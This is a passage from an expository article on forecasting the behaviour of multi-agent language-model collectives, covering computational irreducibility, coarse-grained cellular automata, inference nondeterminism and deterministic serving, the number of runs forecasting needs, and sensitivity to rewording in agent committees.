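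Not everyone accepts this. Wilson objects that a weakly emergent state, as Bedau defines it, could still be nothing over and above the states of the parts, in which case the definition tells us only about the limits of our knowledge. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) calls irreducibility itself "largely epistemological in nature". Zwirn divides the question. The absence of a shortcut is objective, but the surprise people feel is not, and beings who could run through thousands of steps in their heads would probably find Langton's ant quite dull. (The ant is a simple automaton that wanders in an apparently random way for about 10,000 steps and then builds a straight road forever, in a pattern that repeats every 104 steps.)

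Forecasters can leave most of this unsettled, but they need to know whether a shortcut exists, and the evidence for one can depend on how someone describes the system. Zwirn reports that Reisinger and colleagues took a game with easily predictable rules and rewrote it in an equivalent form that appeared irreducible. If an easily predictable system can look irreducible in a different notation, then a forecaster's failure to find a shortcut is fairly weak evidence that there is none.

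*Strengthening Weak Emergence* objects that Bedau's definition also covers patternless noise, as long as the noise can be derived only by simulation. It therefore also requires a weakly emergent state to have a description shorter than a full list of its cells. If any short program counts as a description, this condition still admits some states that look random. For example, "Run Rule 30 for 1,000 steps from one black cell" produces a random-looking row, but is far shorter than a list of the colours of the row's roughly 2,000 cells.

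### Predictable summaries of unpredictable automata

A forecaster rarely needs the colour of every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*, asked whether a summary of an automaton might be predictable when its details are not. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block by a single cell. To do this they needed a grouping, which decides for every possible block what colour its replacement gets. They then ran the original rule for N steps and checked whether a block's new colour always depended only on its own old colour and those of the two blocks beside it. If so, the blocks follow a rule of their own, and for every starting row a:

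P(A^N(a)) = B(P(a))

Here A^N applies the original rule N times, P summarizes a row by replacing each block with its colour, and B is the rule for the blocks. Running the automaton and then summarizing the result must give exactly the same row as summarizing first and then applying B. If two rows with the same summary ever lead to different summaries, the grouping fails and one has to try another.

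The number of possible groupings grows quickly with block size. There are 14 useful ways to sort blocks of two cells into black and white, and 65,534 for blocks of four, the largest size that Israeli and Goldenfeld could search completely. For larger blocks they used a second method, which starts by merging just two kinds of block and merges more only when the equation requires it. They found summaries for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour reversals. In 2006 they suspected that they had failed on these rules because they lacked computing power.

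Some of the summaries were much more useful than others:

| Original automaton | What makes up a block | Rule the blocks follow |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 146, seemingly random | Three cells; black if all three are black | Rule 128: black regions shrink steadily |
| Rule 105 | Two cells; black if they have the same colour | Rule 150: black if an odd number of the three blocks are black |
| Rule 184, a model of one-lane traffic | Two cells; coloured by number of cars | A three-colour rule that shows empty road, moving traffic and jams |
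| Rule 110, universal | Five cells; black if they alternate white, black, white, black, white | Rule 0: everything turns white at once |
| Albert and Culik's universal automaton, with 14 colours | Two cells; four groups | Each block keeps its colour forever |

Rule 146 shows best how this can work. Under this rule, a cell turns black if all three cells are black, or if the cell is white and exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Trying the possibilities shows that three adjacent black cells can come only from five adjacent black cells in the previous row. Those five can come only from seven, and so on, so a black trio after t steps requires 2t + 3 adjacent black cells at the start. If the starting colours are random, with black and white equally likely, the probability of a black trio in a given place after ten steps is 1 in 2^23, or about one in eight million. This calculation requires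 no simulation, even though the cells keep changing in a way that looks random.

The summary can hold even when the details are extremely sensitive to small changes. Israeli and Goldenfeld changed part of a starting row of Rule 146 in a way that left the colours of the blocks unchanged. The difference spread through the row without limit, but the blocks evolved exactly as they would have without it.

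But the figure of 240 counts rules with any valid summary, and the blocks in a summary may follow a rule as complicated as the original. Other summaries are predictable but nearly useless. The summary of Rule 110 shows only that one pattern of five cells can never appear after the start, which doesn't help predict where the particles will go. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call this example trivial. Albert and Culik's universal automaton is a more convincing example, since its summary keeps track of three kinds of lasting structure. But Albert and Culik had left part of its rule open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gap with instructions to copy the cell's colour, which presumably made such a summary easier to find.

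Israeli and Goldenfeld also argue that almost every automaton has a summary if the blocks are large enough. Part of their evidence is that large blocks nearly always include some pattern that the rule can never produce, but such a pattern again yields only a trivial summary. A forecaster needs a summary that is both predictable and informative. In *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, Weeks, Polack and Stepney relate summaries to emergent structure using mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. They find that some valid summaries score highly on this measure.

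### From cells to group outcomes

These results show that a group outcome may have a shortcut even if the micro-state has none. Air pressure is a more familiar example. According to *Prediction* (2010), an office contains about 10^25 air molecules, and the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. People can still predict the pressure. Thomas Schelling's models of segregated neighbourhoods, which Bedau mentions, are an example from social science. They leave out almost everything about real neighbourhoods except that people know their neighbours' social class and prefer neighbours of their own class. These two assumptions are enough to explain how segregation can arise.

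It may be possible to predict an outcome without simulating every step, but even a simple outcome is not guaranteed to have such a shortcut. Suppose a group of agents is instructed to run Rule 30 for a million steps from a single black cell, then meet on Tuesday if the middle cell is black and on Thursday if it is white. There are only two possible outcomes, but nobody knows how to tell which will occur without doing the run. If the agents were instead told to meet on Tuesday whatever the result, they would still compute the same million rows, but anyone could predict the day without doing the run.

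Real groups of language models lie between these two extremes, and each outcome needs its own investigation. For some large populations, researchers have found shortcuts by measuring how a single agent responds to its neighbours. This works because the forecaster need not reproduce everything a model computes. If an agent nearly always adopts the option that most of its recent partners used, the wording of its messages may not affect which option the population settles on.

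### Agents with memory

Universality is easier to establish for AI agents than for Rule 110. A model's context has a maximum length, so a model without other memory has only finitely many possible contexts. But an agent with a computer and storage that can grow without limit can carry out any computation, because the computer can. In principle, an agent could do this without the computer if it kept its working in a file, looked up each step in a table of instructions, and never made a mistake.

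No general method can determine whether a collective will ever take a particular action. Suppose a developer instructs an agent to run a certain program and to delete the shared database if the program stops. A method that could determine, for every such agent, whether it would ever delete the database could also determine whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

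The proof rules out a method that works for all collectives, but the question can still be answered for some individual collectives, often easily. For example, if the database accepts no delete commands from any agent, the agents will never delete it, whatever they compute. Developers can often make it possible to answer whether agents will ever do something by restricting what the agents can do, which is usually more practical than analysing everything they might do.

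Every real collective has finite storage. If it also has no outside inputs and no random draws, it must eventually return to an earlier micro-state and then repeat itself forever, so a long enough run would reveal the answer to every question about its future. But the repetition might not begin until long after the hardware had decayed, because a single gigabyte of memory has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, a number with about 2.4 billion digits.

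Questions with a deadline are decidable for a simpler reason. If a collective will run for 1,000 turns, with a limit on how long each message and tool call can take, a forecaster can simulate all 1,000 turns and see what happens. If the agents sample their tokens, there are still only finitely many possible transcripts, so the exact probability of any outcome is a finite sum.

Universality puts one limit on shortcuts for finite runs. Complexity theorists have proved that some problems require a number of operations that grows exponentially with the length of the input, and agents with a computer can be set to work on these problems. If a forecaster could always jump to turn t in a time that depended only on the number of digits in t, as one can with Rule 90, the forecaster could solve these problems quickly, which is impossible. So no single method provides such a jump for every collective.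 A forecaster might still be able to save half the work on all of them, or nearly all the work on a collective that somebody uses.

Nobody has proved that any deployed collective is irreducible, and it is not obvious what such a proof would look like. Zwirn's definition applies to functions with a value for every n, whereas a deployed group stops after a certain number of turns. For any finite run, there is a program that looks up the results in a stored table instead of computing them, even if nobody could write that program without first doing the run. The group also receives messages and random draws, so there is no single f(n) until someone fixes them. An idealized group that ran forever on fixed inputs would avoid these problems, but it would be much more complicated than Rule 110, which nobody has proved irreducible either.

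### Predicting without a shortcut

Even a collective with no shortcut can be predictable, because a forecaster can run a copy of it first. The prediction only has to arrive before the event, even if it takes as much computation as the event itself. Deployed agents also spend much of their time waiting for people to reply or for slow tools to finish. A negotiation that lasts a week might need only an hour of computing, and a copy that receives the same replies without the delays could finish on the first morning.

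Copies of the two agents from the earlier example could run through the conversation the night before. Given the same random draws and the same calendar, they would choose Thursday. If a colleague then booked Thursday before the real conversation, the forecast would be wrong because an input had changed. A formula as good as the one for Rule 90 would have given the same wrong answer.

Without a shortcut, the work of prediction grows with the length of the run. If a copy runs ten times as fast as the original, predicting the next ten days takes one day, and predicting the next ten years takes a year. With Rule 90, which has a shortcut, a person can work out a cell at step one billion almost as quickly as a cell at step one million, because the binary form of a billion is only ten digits longer.

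## Random sampling, exact replay and forecasts of probabilities

Two runs of the same collective from the same starting micro-state usually produce different transcripts. The differences come from the random draws that select tokens, rounding in the hardware, and the order in which the agents' messages arrive. An operator can control some of these causes more easily than others.

### Random draws and seeds

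Sampling noise is the variation caused by drawing tokens at random. For example, a draw of 0.30 gave Tuesday, but a draw of 0.80 would have given Thursday. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists sampling noise among the reasons older theories of communicating programs do not apply to language models, since every message is a sample from a probability distribution.

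The draws normally come from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long list of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same list, so an operator who sets the seeds can know every value of u(t) in the update rule.

Each request needs its own seed. A server answers many requests at once, and if those requests all draw random numbers from one list, a request gets a different number when its position in the group changes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving every request its own generator.

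### Rounding and the order of addition

Fixing the seeds is not enough, because computers round. A model's scores come from sums of thousands of products, and the hardware keeps only a few digits of each intermediate result. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 10.0, 0.04 and −9.99:

```
10.0 + 0.04 = 10.04, rounded to 10.0     then 10.0 − 9.99 = 0.01
10.0 − 9.99 = 0.01                       then 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05
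```

The exact answer is 0.05, but adding in the first order loses the 0.04. Suppose this sum is the score of the token "Tuesday", and "Thursday" scores 0.03. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring token will write "Thursday" if the hardware adds in the first order and "Tuesday" if it adds in the second.

Many models run in a number format called BF16, which keeps the equivalent of two or three decimal digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show that adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16 gives two different sums, depending on the order. In FP32, which keeps about seven digits, both orders give the same sum. They also found the exact word at which a model's two answers to the same question first differed. In one answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model wrote "have"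 instead of "know".

When an agent samples, rounding slightly shifts the boundaries between the tokens' intervals. A token changes only if the random draw falls between the old boundary and the new one. This is rare for any single token, but if one in a million changed, a large collective's run of two billion tokens would contain about 2,000 changed tokens. A single changed token is enough to send the rest of a text in another direction.

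### Why strangers' requests matter at temperature 0

None of this would cause variation if the hardware always added in the same order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) attributes the changes in order to the varying load on the server. It rejects the common explanation that a graphics processor (GPU) works on many parts of a sum at the same time and adds them up as they finish. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same bits every time, and the programs that compute a language model's scores rarely add parts in the order they finish.

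A server saves time by computing the next token for many requests together, in a batch. Zhao and colleagues show how batching can change a result, using an example with two processors and a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the row is alone in its batch, one processor adds a and b while the other adds c and d, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four rows, there is enough work to keep both processors busy, so one processor adds the whole row from left to right, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results can differ in the last digit, even though the four numbers are the same.

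Even at a temperature of 0, where there are no random draws, an agent's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that changing the number of requests in a batch often altered the result for the first request, but changing the words in the other requests never did. The batch size is therefore an outside input and belongs in e(t) in the update rule. Cankaya also found that some programs for compressed models are an exception to the rule about order of arrival. They do add numbers in the order they arrive, and with these programs even identical runs gave different results.

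### How much the outputs vary

Thinking Machines Lab gave a model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware. They ran four small models in 12 settings, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes, and had the models always choose the most likely token. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, one reasoning model's answers diverged at some point between settings on over 90% of problems in BF16, but on only 2.2% in FP32. On the 30 harder problems of a 2024 competition, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points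 across the settings, and the length of its answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

Changes to the text do not always change the result. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. With standard settings, the load alone changed the text of 790 answers but the final number in only 33. These problems are easy for the model, which gets about 94% of them right, so different texts often lead to the same number. When agents negotiate, there may be no single outcome that different texts would lead to.

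Rounding also affects estimates of probabilities less than it affects transcripts. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of the competition problems, average accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of up to 1.7 points across settings. With 64 answers per problem, it was below 0.9 points. Rounding acts here much like extra random draws, which average out over many runs. A forecaster estimating how often a group chooses Thursday can therefore mostly ignore rounding, unless they also need the exact transcript.

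### Repairs and their cost in speed

The most direct fix is to write programs that add numbers in the same order at any batch size. With such programs, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the programs ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with the standard programs, 55 seconds with its first fixed-order version and 42 seconds after improving one part of that version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a popular program for serving models, soon built on this work.

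In early versions of this repair, one request for a repeatable answer could slow down all the others in its batch. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured 931 tokens per second from a server handling 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 had to be deterministic, the whole batch switched to the slower programs and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second. They proposed generating tokens as usual, then recomputing them in groups of a fixed size and discarding everything after the first mismatch. Only requests that need determinism go through this check, and more than half of those pass without losing a token.

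Zhao and colleagues keep the standard programs for most of the work and pad every batch with dummy requests to a fixed size. In one test, a step took 19.4 milliseconds without any repair, 32.6 with padding and 88.4 with fixed-order programs. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast programs already add in a fixed order, and that results vary when the server switches between programs as the load changes. Their system chooses the program in advance. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, while the deterministic modes built into two common serving programs take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

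Gond and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that operators mostly used deterministic serving only for debugging and verification. Overhead is becoming a weaker reason to limit it to those uses. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer of a large production model reports that its programs give the same results end to end regardless of batch size, and that this adds negligible overhead to generating tokens, although this is the developer's own assessment.

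Most of these repairs work only while the hardware and software stay the same. Zhao and colleagues explicitly exclude other GPU types, software versions and number formats from their guarantee. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a way to get the same results on different GPU types by using only arithmetic operations that every type rounds the same way.

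### The order of messages

Even if a server returns the same text at any load, the load can change how long it takes. Suppose agent A proposes Tuesday and agent B proposes Thursday to agent C, which accepts whichever proposal arrives first. On a quiet server, A finishes in 2.0 seconds and B in 2.1, so the group meets on Tuesday. On a busy server, A's request waits in a queue for half a second, so B's proposal arrives first and the group meets on Thursday. A and B write the same tokens in both cases, but C reads them in a different order.

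The order also matters when agents share a file. *S-Bus* (2026) defines a "structural race condition" as a case in which two agents read the same version of a record and both write to it, the second without rereading it after the first has written. For example, suppose agents A and B both read a file that shows a budget of 100. A spends 30 and writes 70, while B spends 50 and writes 50. The file ends up showing whichever number was written last, although only 20 is left.

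Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested how much the order in which agents speak can affect a decision when their weights and instructions stay the same. Four agents, acting as regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate, considered 5,760 invented credit applications one after another, and the last agent made the decision. The experimenters ran all 24 orders. With a small model, the share of approved applications ranged from 67% to more than 95%, and with a model of 70 billion weights it varied by 14 points. Approvals were lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did. The paper reports the size of the effect inconsistently, elsewhere giving ranges of 59 points for small models and at least 21 for large ones, but even the lower figures are large for a change in order alone.

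Bajaj and colleagues set the orders themselves, so they did not measure how often chance differences in timing would produce them. Other experiments randomize the order, as in one part of *Physics of Agents* (2026), where agents that act later see newer messages. An operator can eliminate this variation by having the agents decide in parallel without reading one another's messages, but this also removes most of what makes the group a collective. In the credit experiment, it made the effect of order disappear.

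A less drastic method is to divide the run into rounds and deliver all of a round's messages, in a fixed order, when the last agent has finished. The faster agents then have to wait for the slowest. If one answer in a hundred takes 60 seconds and the rest take 10, a group of 1,000 agents will have at least one slow answer in practically every round, and nearly all the agents will sit idle for 50 seconds.

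### What an exact replay requires

To repeat a past run token for token, an experimenter has to know everything that entered the update rule. Cankaya lists what a single model requires apart from the sampling settings: the GPU type, the exact weights, how the GPUs divide the work, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. For a collective, the experimenter also needs to know the agents' memories, their tools, and the order of events. *MAServeBench* (2026) and *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describe software for recording these.

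| What to record | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Every agent's starting context, memory, files and tool state | The starting micro-state, s(0) |
| The exact weights, in the compressed form the server used | The scores of all tokens |
| Type and number of GPUs, division of work among them, software versions | How the hardware adds and rounds |
| Batch size at every step, unless the programs are insensitive to it | The order of addition |
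| Temperature, sampling method, and the seed of each request | Which token the software picks |
| The order in which agents read, wrote and acted | What each context contained at each turn |
| All user messages, tool results, web pages and clock readings | The outside inputs, e(t) |

Most of this information takes little space to store. The batch size, for example, is one whole number per step. Access is more often the problem. A customer who rents a commercial model can't see its weights or the other requests on the server, so only the provider could carry out the replay.

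Some tools avoid most of these requirements by playing back the agents' recorded actions instead of having the agents choose again. *AgentReplay* (2026) describes one built to compare server speeds, a purpose that playback suits. But a playback would reproduce the same transcript even with the wrong weights loaded, so it is not evidence that the weights and rules determine what a group does.

That requires recomputing the tokens. Xin and colleagues did so for 512 answers to mathematics problems, sampled at a temperature of 1 with recorded seeds, and every answer was identical to the last bit across different batches. These were separate answers rather than messages between agents, but a collective adds only the passing of text between contexts, so the same method should work for a whole run if the order of messages and the outside inputs are also the same.

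### From replay to forecast

A successful replay shows what determined a past run, but a forecaster can't record the draws of a run that hasn't happened yet. The two agents with the calendar will choose Thursday in every replay of their conversation, so a thousand replays would not help estimate the 29% probability of Friday. The forecaster has to give each run new seeds and count how often the agents choose Friday.

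The number of runs depends on the precision the forecaster wants. If an outcome has a probability p, and the estimate should fall within a distance d of it in 95% of cases, the standard formula is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For an outcome with a probability of 30% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0009, or about 900 runs. A forecaster who has no estimate of p should assume 50%, which requires the most runs, about 1,070. The formula doesn't include the number of possible transcripts or the number of agents, so the 10^30 branches of a single message don't increase the number of runs needed. A run with 1,000 agents is a single observation of which day the group chose, because the agents influenced each other.

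Forecasting rare events takes far more runs. If an event has probability p per run, the probability that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1/10,000, this falls below 5% at about 30,000 runs. So if 30,000 runs pass without the event, the forecaster can conclude with 95% confidence that its probability is below one in 10,000. Cankaya applies the same formula to auditors looking for false records, and calculates that 32,000 samples would have a 96% chance of catching a fraud that affects one record in 10,000.

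This test is hard to pass even for a group that is safe enough. If the true probability is one in 20,000, half the limit, the event will occur at least once in 30,000 runs about 78% of the time. The forecaster then needs more runs to reach the same conclusion, about 47,000 in total if the event occurs only once.

The cost depends on the size of the collective. Suppose 1,000 agents each take 1,000 turns and write 2,000 tokens per turn, for a total of two billion tokens per run. Providers' prices differ widely between models, so the table assumes a round $10 per million output tokens.

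| Purpose | Runs | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 2 billion | $20,000 |
| Estimate a 30% outcome to within 10 points | 81 | 162 billion | $1.6 million |
| Estimate it to within 3 points | 900 | 1.8 trillion | $18 million |
| Estimate it to within 1 point | 8,100 | 16.2 trillion | $162 million |
| Show that an event is rarer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60 trillion | $600 million |

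At $1 per million tokens, all the costs would be a tenth as high. The costs exclude the tokens that the agents read. If an agent reads 20,000 tokens each turn at $1 per million, every cost doubles. Cankaya cites a figure of about two trillion tokens a day, including prompts, for OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. The last row of the table corresponds to a month of that traffic.

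A company about to deploy a collective of this size can therefore afford a margin of 10 points, and might afford 3 points if the stakes are high. Few would pay for the runs in the last row. But for a collective of ten agents that take 100 turns each, one run costs $20 and 30,000 runs cost $600,000.

### Fixing the seeds in deployment

It seems easier to choose the seeds before deployment and rehearse the run on a copy that uses them. If the collective receives nothing from outside, and the operator fixes the rounding and the order of messages, the rehearsal will give the exact transcript of the deployed run, barring hardware faults.

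In the example, one rehearsal costs $20,000, against $18 million for the 900 runs. Deterministic serving slows both the rehearsal and the real run, by 4 to 17% per token if the figures of Xin and colleagues carry over, and the agents have to wait for one another in every round.

The operator could choose among seeds. If 30% of runs end badly, it takes 1.4 rehearsals on average to find a seed that leads to a good ending. This would improve outcomes for a closed collective without anyone having to understand why some runs go wrong.

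However, most deployed collectives are not closed, and an unexpected message from a user can invalidate the rehearsal as a changed calendar would. The seed the operator picked may then be no better than any other, and the risk may return to 30%. The operator could rehearse every likely message, but if users can give any of ten replies at each of five points in a run, there are 100,000 combinations. Even if runs that begin with the same replies share their early turns, the rehearsals soon require more computation than the 900 runs would have.

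Fixed seeds also have to stay secret, because anyone who had them, along with the weights and the rules, could run the same simulation. In a negotiation, the other side could try a hundred opening offers on a copy of the agents and send the real agents the one that worked best.

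## Sensitivity to small differences in the starting conditions

Running a copy of an AI collective predicts the original's behavior exactly only if the copy starts in the same micro-state and receives the same inputs. Forecasters often know these only approximately, for example because a user might phrase a request slightly differently than expected. Whether a small difference ruins the forecast depends on whether it grows or shrinks as the agents respond to one another. A system is called sensitive to initial conditions if small differences in its starting state grow into large differences later.

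### The Lyapunov exponent and the forecast horizon

A standard example is the logistic map, a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

x(t+1) = 4 · x(t) · (1 − x(t))

The rule involves no chance. Two runs whose starting values differ by one millionth go as follows:

| Step | Start at 0.300000 | Start at 0.300001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0879 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
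| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

For ten steps the second run is a good forecast of the first, and by step 20 it is worthless.

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast such differences grow. If two runs start a very small distance δ(0) apart and are δ(K) apart after K steps, the exponent over those steps is:

λ = (1/K) · ln(δ(K)/δ(0))

The difference grows if the exponent is positive and shrinks if it is negative. If a state consists of many numbers, a difference may grow in some directions and shrink in others, so *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) defines the exponent by the direction in which the difference grows most. For the logistic map, the long-run exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69, so a small difference doubles at each step on average.

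The forecast horizon follows from this. If a difference grows at a steady rate, then δ(t) = δ(0) · e^(λt). The forecast is useful until δ(t) reaches the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting the two equal, dividing by δ(0) and taking logarithms gives:

t = (1/λ) · ln(tolerated error / initial error)

With an initial error of 0.000001 and a tolerated error of 0.05, the horizon is ln(50,000)/0.69, or about 15.6 steps. The two runs in the table pass the tolerated error between steps 15 and 16, when the gap between them grows from 0.026 to 0.071. Because the horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error, measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately would add only ten steps.

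The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found this kind of sensitivity in 1963 in a model of the atmosphere with only three variables. Farid notes that it limits how far ahead forecasters can predict the weather, because even the most accurate measurements of the air are imperfect.

The formula is only a guide. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, point out that the exponent is strictly an average for infinitely small errors over infinite time, and an error of ordinary size may grow much faster for a while. A positive exponent is also not enough for chaos. The difference between two savings accounts with the same interest rate grows exponentially, but neither balance is erratic. A common working definition of chaos therefore also requires that the system stay within bounds, as the logistic map does.

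Sensitivity is also different from irreducibility. This version of the logistic map has a shortcut, x(t) = sin²(2^t · arcsin √x(0)), so anyone who knows the starting value exactly can calculate a distant step without simulating the steps before it. But any error in the starting angle doubles with each step, so someone who knows the starting value to only six digits can't use the shortcut to predict a distant step.

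### How a collective differs from the weather

An operator can copy every file, context and memory in an AI collective exactly, which nobody can do with the atmosphere. With an exact copy, the initial error is zero, so the formula sets no limit on the prediction horizon. The logistic map is chaotic, yet it gives the same numbers every time it runs on the same computer from the same starting value.

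Sensitivity therefore prevents prediction only when something is not known exactly, such as what users will write, how someone will word the task, or how the software will execute. Execution can vary because rounding can differ between machines, as *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) also emphasises. A developer can ignore sensitivity altogether when running a fixed task on fixed hardware, but not when releasing the same agents to the public.

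Text also differs from air in that it cannot change by less than one token. Smaller differences can exist inside the model, and Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied these in *Chaos in reason* by slightly altering the numbers that represent a prompt. They had a single model continue from both the original and the altered version, without random draws. In about 90% of pairs, the two texts were identical at first and only the model's internal state differed. Sometimes this difference even shrank, which gives a negative exponent. Then one token came out differently, each run read its own new token, and the texts separated quickly.

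Jaca and colleagues regard this as strong sensitivity but say the jumps prevent a robust estimate of the exponent. Farid lists the exponent for text generation as unmeasured. So forecasters can't yet use the horizon formula to calculate how many messages ahead a collective is predictable. For an internal difference, how long it takes to first change a token may matter more than any average growth rate.

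### Twenty wordings of the same case

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) ran the most direct test on a group in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*. A committee of five agents discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and then chose one of three options. The 12 scenarios included two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. In every round, each agent read the scenario, a table of the committee's current preferences and the most recent arguments. It then wrote its own argument and a line of numbers showing how strongly it favoured each option.

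All five agents ran on one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a single GPU. The experimenters always chose the model's most likely next token and fixed every setting that might vary. Exact repeats of a run gave identical results, so neither sampling noise nor rounding could explain any differences they found later.

The experimenters then changed only the text of the scenario. Each scenario had 20 versions: the original, ten rephrasings written by an AI, and nine that differed only in formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same numbers, options and constraints.

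The committees' average preferences moved apart over the rounds in nearly all scenarios, whether or not the agents had assigned roles such as chair or advocate for welfare. The final decision often changed too. Shimao and colleagues measured this variation in decisions as the share of versions that did not lead to the most common one, so a score of 0.60 means that only 8 of the 20 versions led to it. The scores were especially high in four scenarios, one each on health, income, speech and climate.

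Some of this fragility may not come from discussion, because a single model can also answer differently when someone rewords a question. The experimenters therefore had the same agents judge each version once, without reading one another's arguments. These decisions were often less fragile than those made after a full discussion, particularly in the health, income and climate scenarios. The experimenters conclude that rewording alone causes some variation and that discussion tends to increase it.

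The independent agents in that comparison differed in two ways, since they did not read what other agents wrote and did not reconsider their answer 19 times. One agent that argued with itself for 20 rounds might drift just as far. The Lyapunov exponent also describes the growth of infinitesimal differences, whereas a rephrasing may change dozens of tokens, and there is no agreed way to express its size as a number for the horizon formula.

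The result is still serious for a forecaster, because someone who ran the committee on one wording could be confidently wrong about another that any reader would consider equivalent. Weather forecasters handle a similar problem by running their models from many slightly different starts. A forecaster can likewise run the committee on many plausible wordings and report how often each option wins. Twenty wordings are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample of the wordings people would use, a share of 40% would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

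### Growth rates on commercial services

Shimao and colleagues also ran committees on commercial models through the providers' servers. They repeated each run about 20 times with the same wording and the temperature set to 0, but the runs still differed. To measure how fast the runs separated, they computed D(t), the average distance between the committees' preferences in each round. They then fitted a straight line to ln D(t) over rounds 3 to 20 and used its slope as their estimate of λ.

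For one health scenario they report four slopes. A slope of λ corresponds to a doubling time of ln 2/λ, and to growth by a factor of e^(17λ) between rounds 3 and 20:

| Committee | Slope per round | Doubling time | Growth, rounds 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 31 rounds | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | 13 rounds | 2.5 times |
| Several models, no roles | 0.0947 | 7 rounds | 5.0 times |
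| Several models, with roles | 0.0519 | 13 rounds | 2.4 times |

Differences grow more slowly in these committees than in the logistic map, which doubles a difference at every step. The committee of identical models without roles would need longer than its whole discussion to double a difference. Mixing models and assigning roles each raised the growth rate, but doing both gave a lower rate than mixing models alone, so more diverse committees are not always less stable.

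However, these slopes mix noise with growth, so they can't be read as Lyapunov exponents. A Lyapunov exponent describes how a difference present at the start grows or shrinks. On a commercial server, new differences can enter in every round, for example through changes in batch size, and they add up even if the agents don't amplify them. If each round shifted a committee's preferences by a small random amount, and the agents neither magnified nor corrected the shift, the distance between two runs would grow with the square root of the number of rounds, as in any random walk. Fitting the same kind of line to that curve over rounds 3 to 20 gives a slope of 0.051.

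This is almost the same as the slopes of the two committees with roles, so their runs separated about as fast as accumulated noise would separate them without any sensitivity to the starting conditions. The runs of the mixed committee without roles separated faster, but their slope of 0.0947 is still slightly below the 0.102 that would result if the distance grew by the same amount every round. A positive slope over 18 rounds therefore does not establish exponential growth. The same caution applies to the slopes from the 20 wordings, although that experiment excluded new noise. Shimao and colleagues acknowledge that their repeated runs on commercial models are weaker evidence of growth from small differences than the controlled experiment. They call their slopes "operational instability indices" and do not claim to have proved chaos.

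### The effect of a shorter memory

If agents magnify differences by reading and reusing one another's arguments, they should diverge less when they can see fewer arguments. In the standard setup, an agent could read the last 15 arguments, or three rounds' worth for a committee of five. Shimao and colleagues cut this to three arguments in four scenarios, and the slope fell in all of them. In two scenarios, one on immigration and one on climate, they let agents read only the latest argument, and the slope was again lower than in the standard setup.

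These runs also used commercial models, so the lower slopes could mean that the agents amplified small differences less, that old noise disappeared from their contexts sooner, or both. Either would help a forecaster, but some divergence remained. The experiment also did not measure the quality of the agents' decisions, which may be worse when an agent forgets most of the discussion.

Jaca and colleagues found a related effect in a single model by limiting the window of previous tokens it could use. With a window of intermediate size, the altered prompt sometimes fell outside the window before it had changed any output token. The two runs then had the same input and never diverged. A committee could lose a difference in the same way if its agents saw only recent arguments and those arguments happened to be the same in both runs. But in the experiment with 20 wordings, the agents reread the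 scenario in every round, so the difference in wording always remained in their input.

### How one near-tie changes a decision

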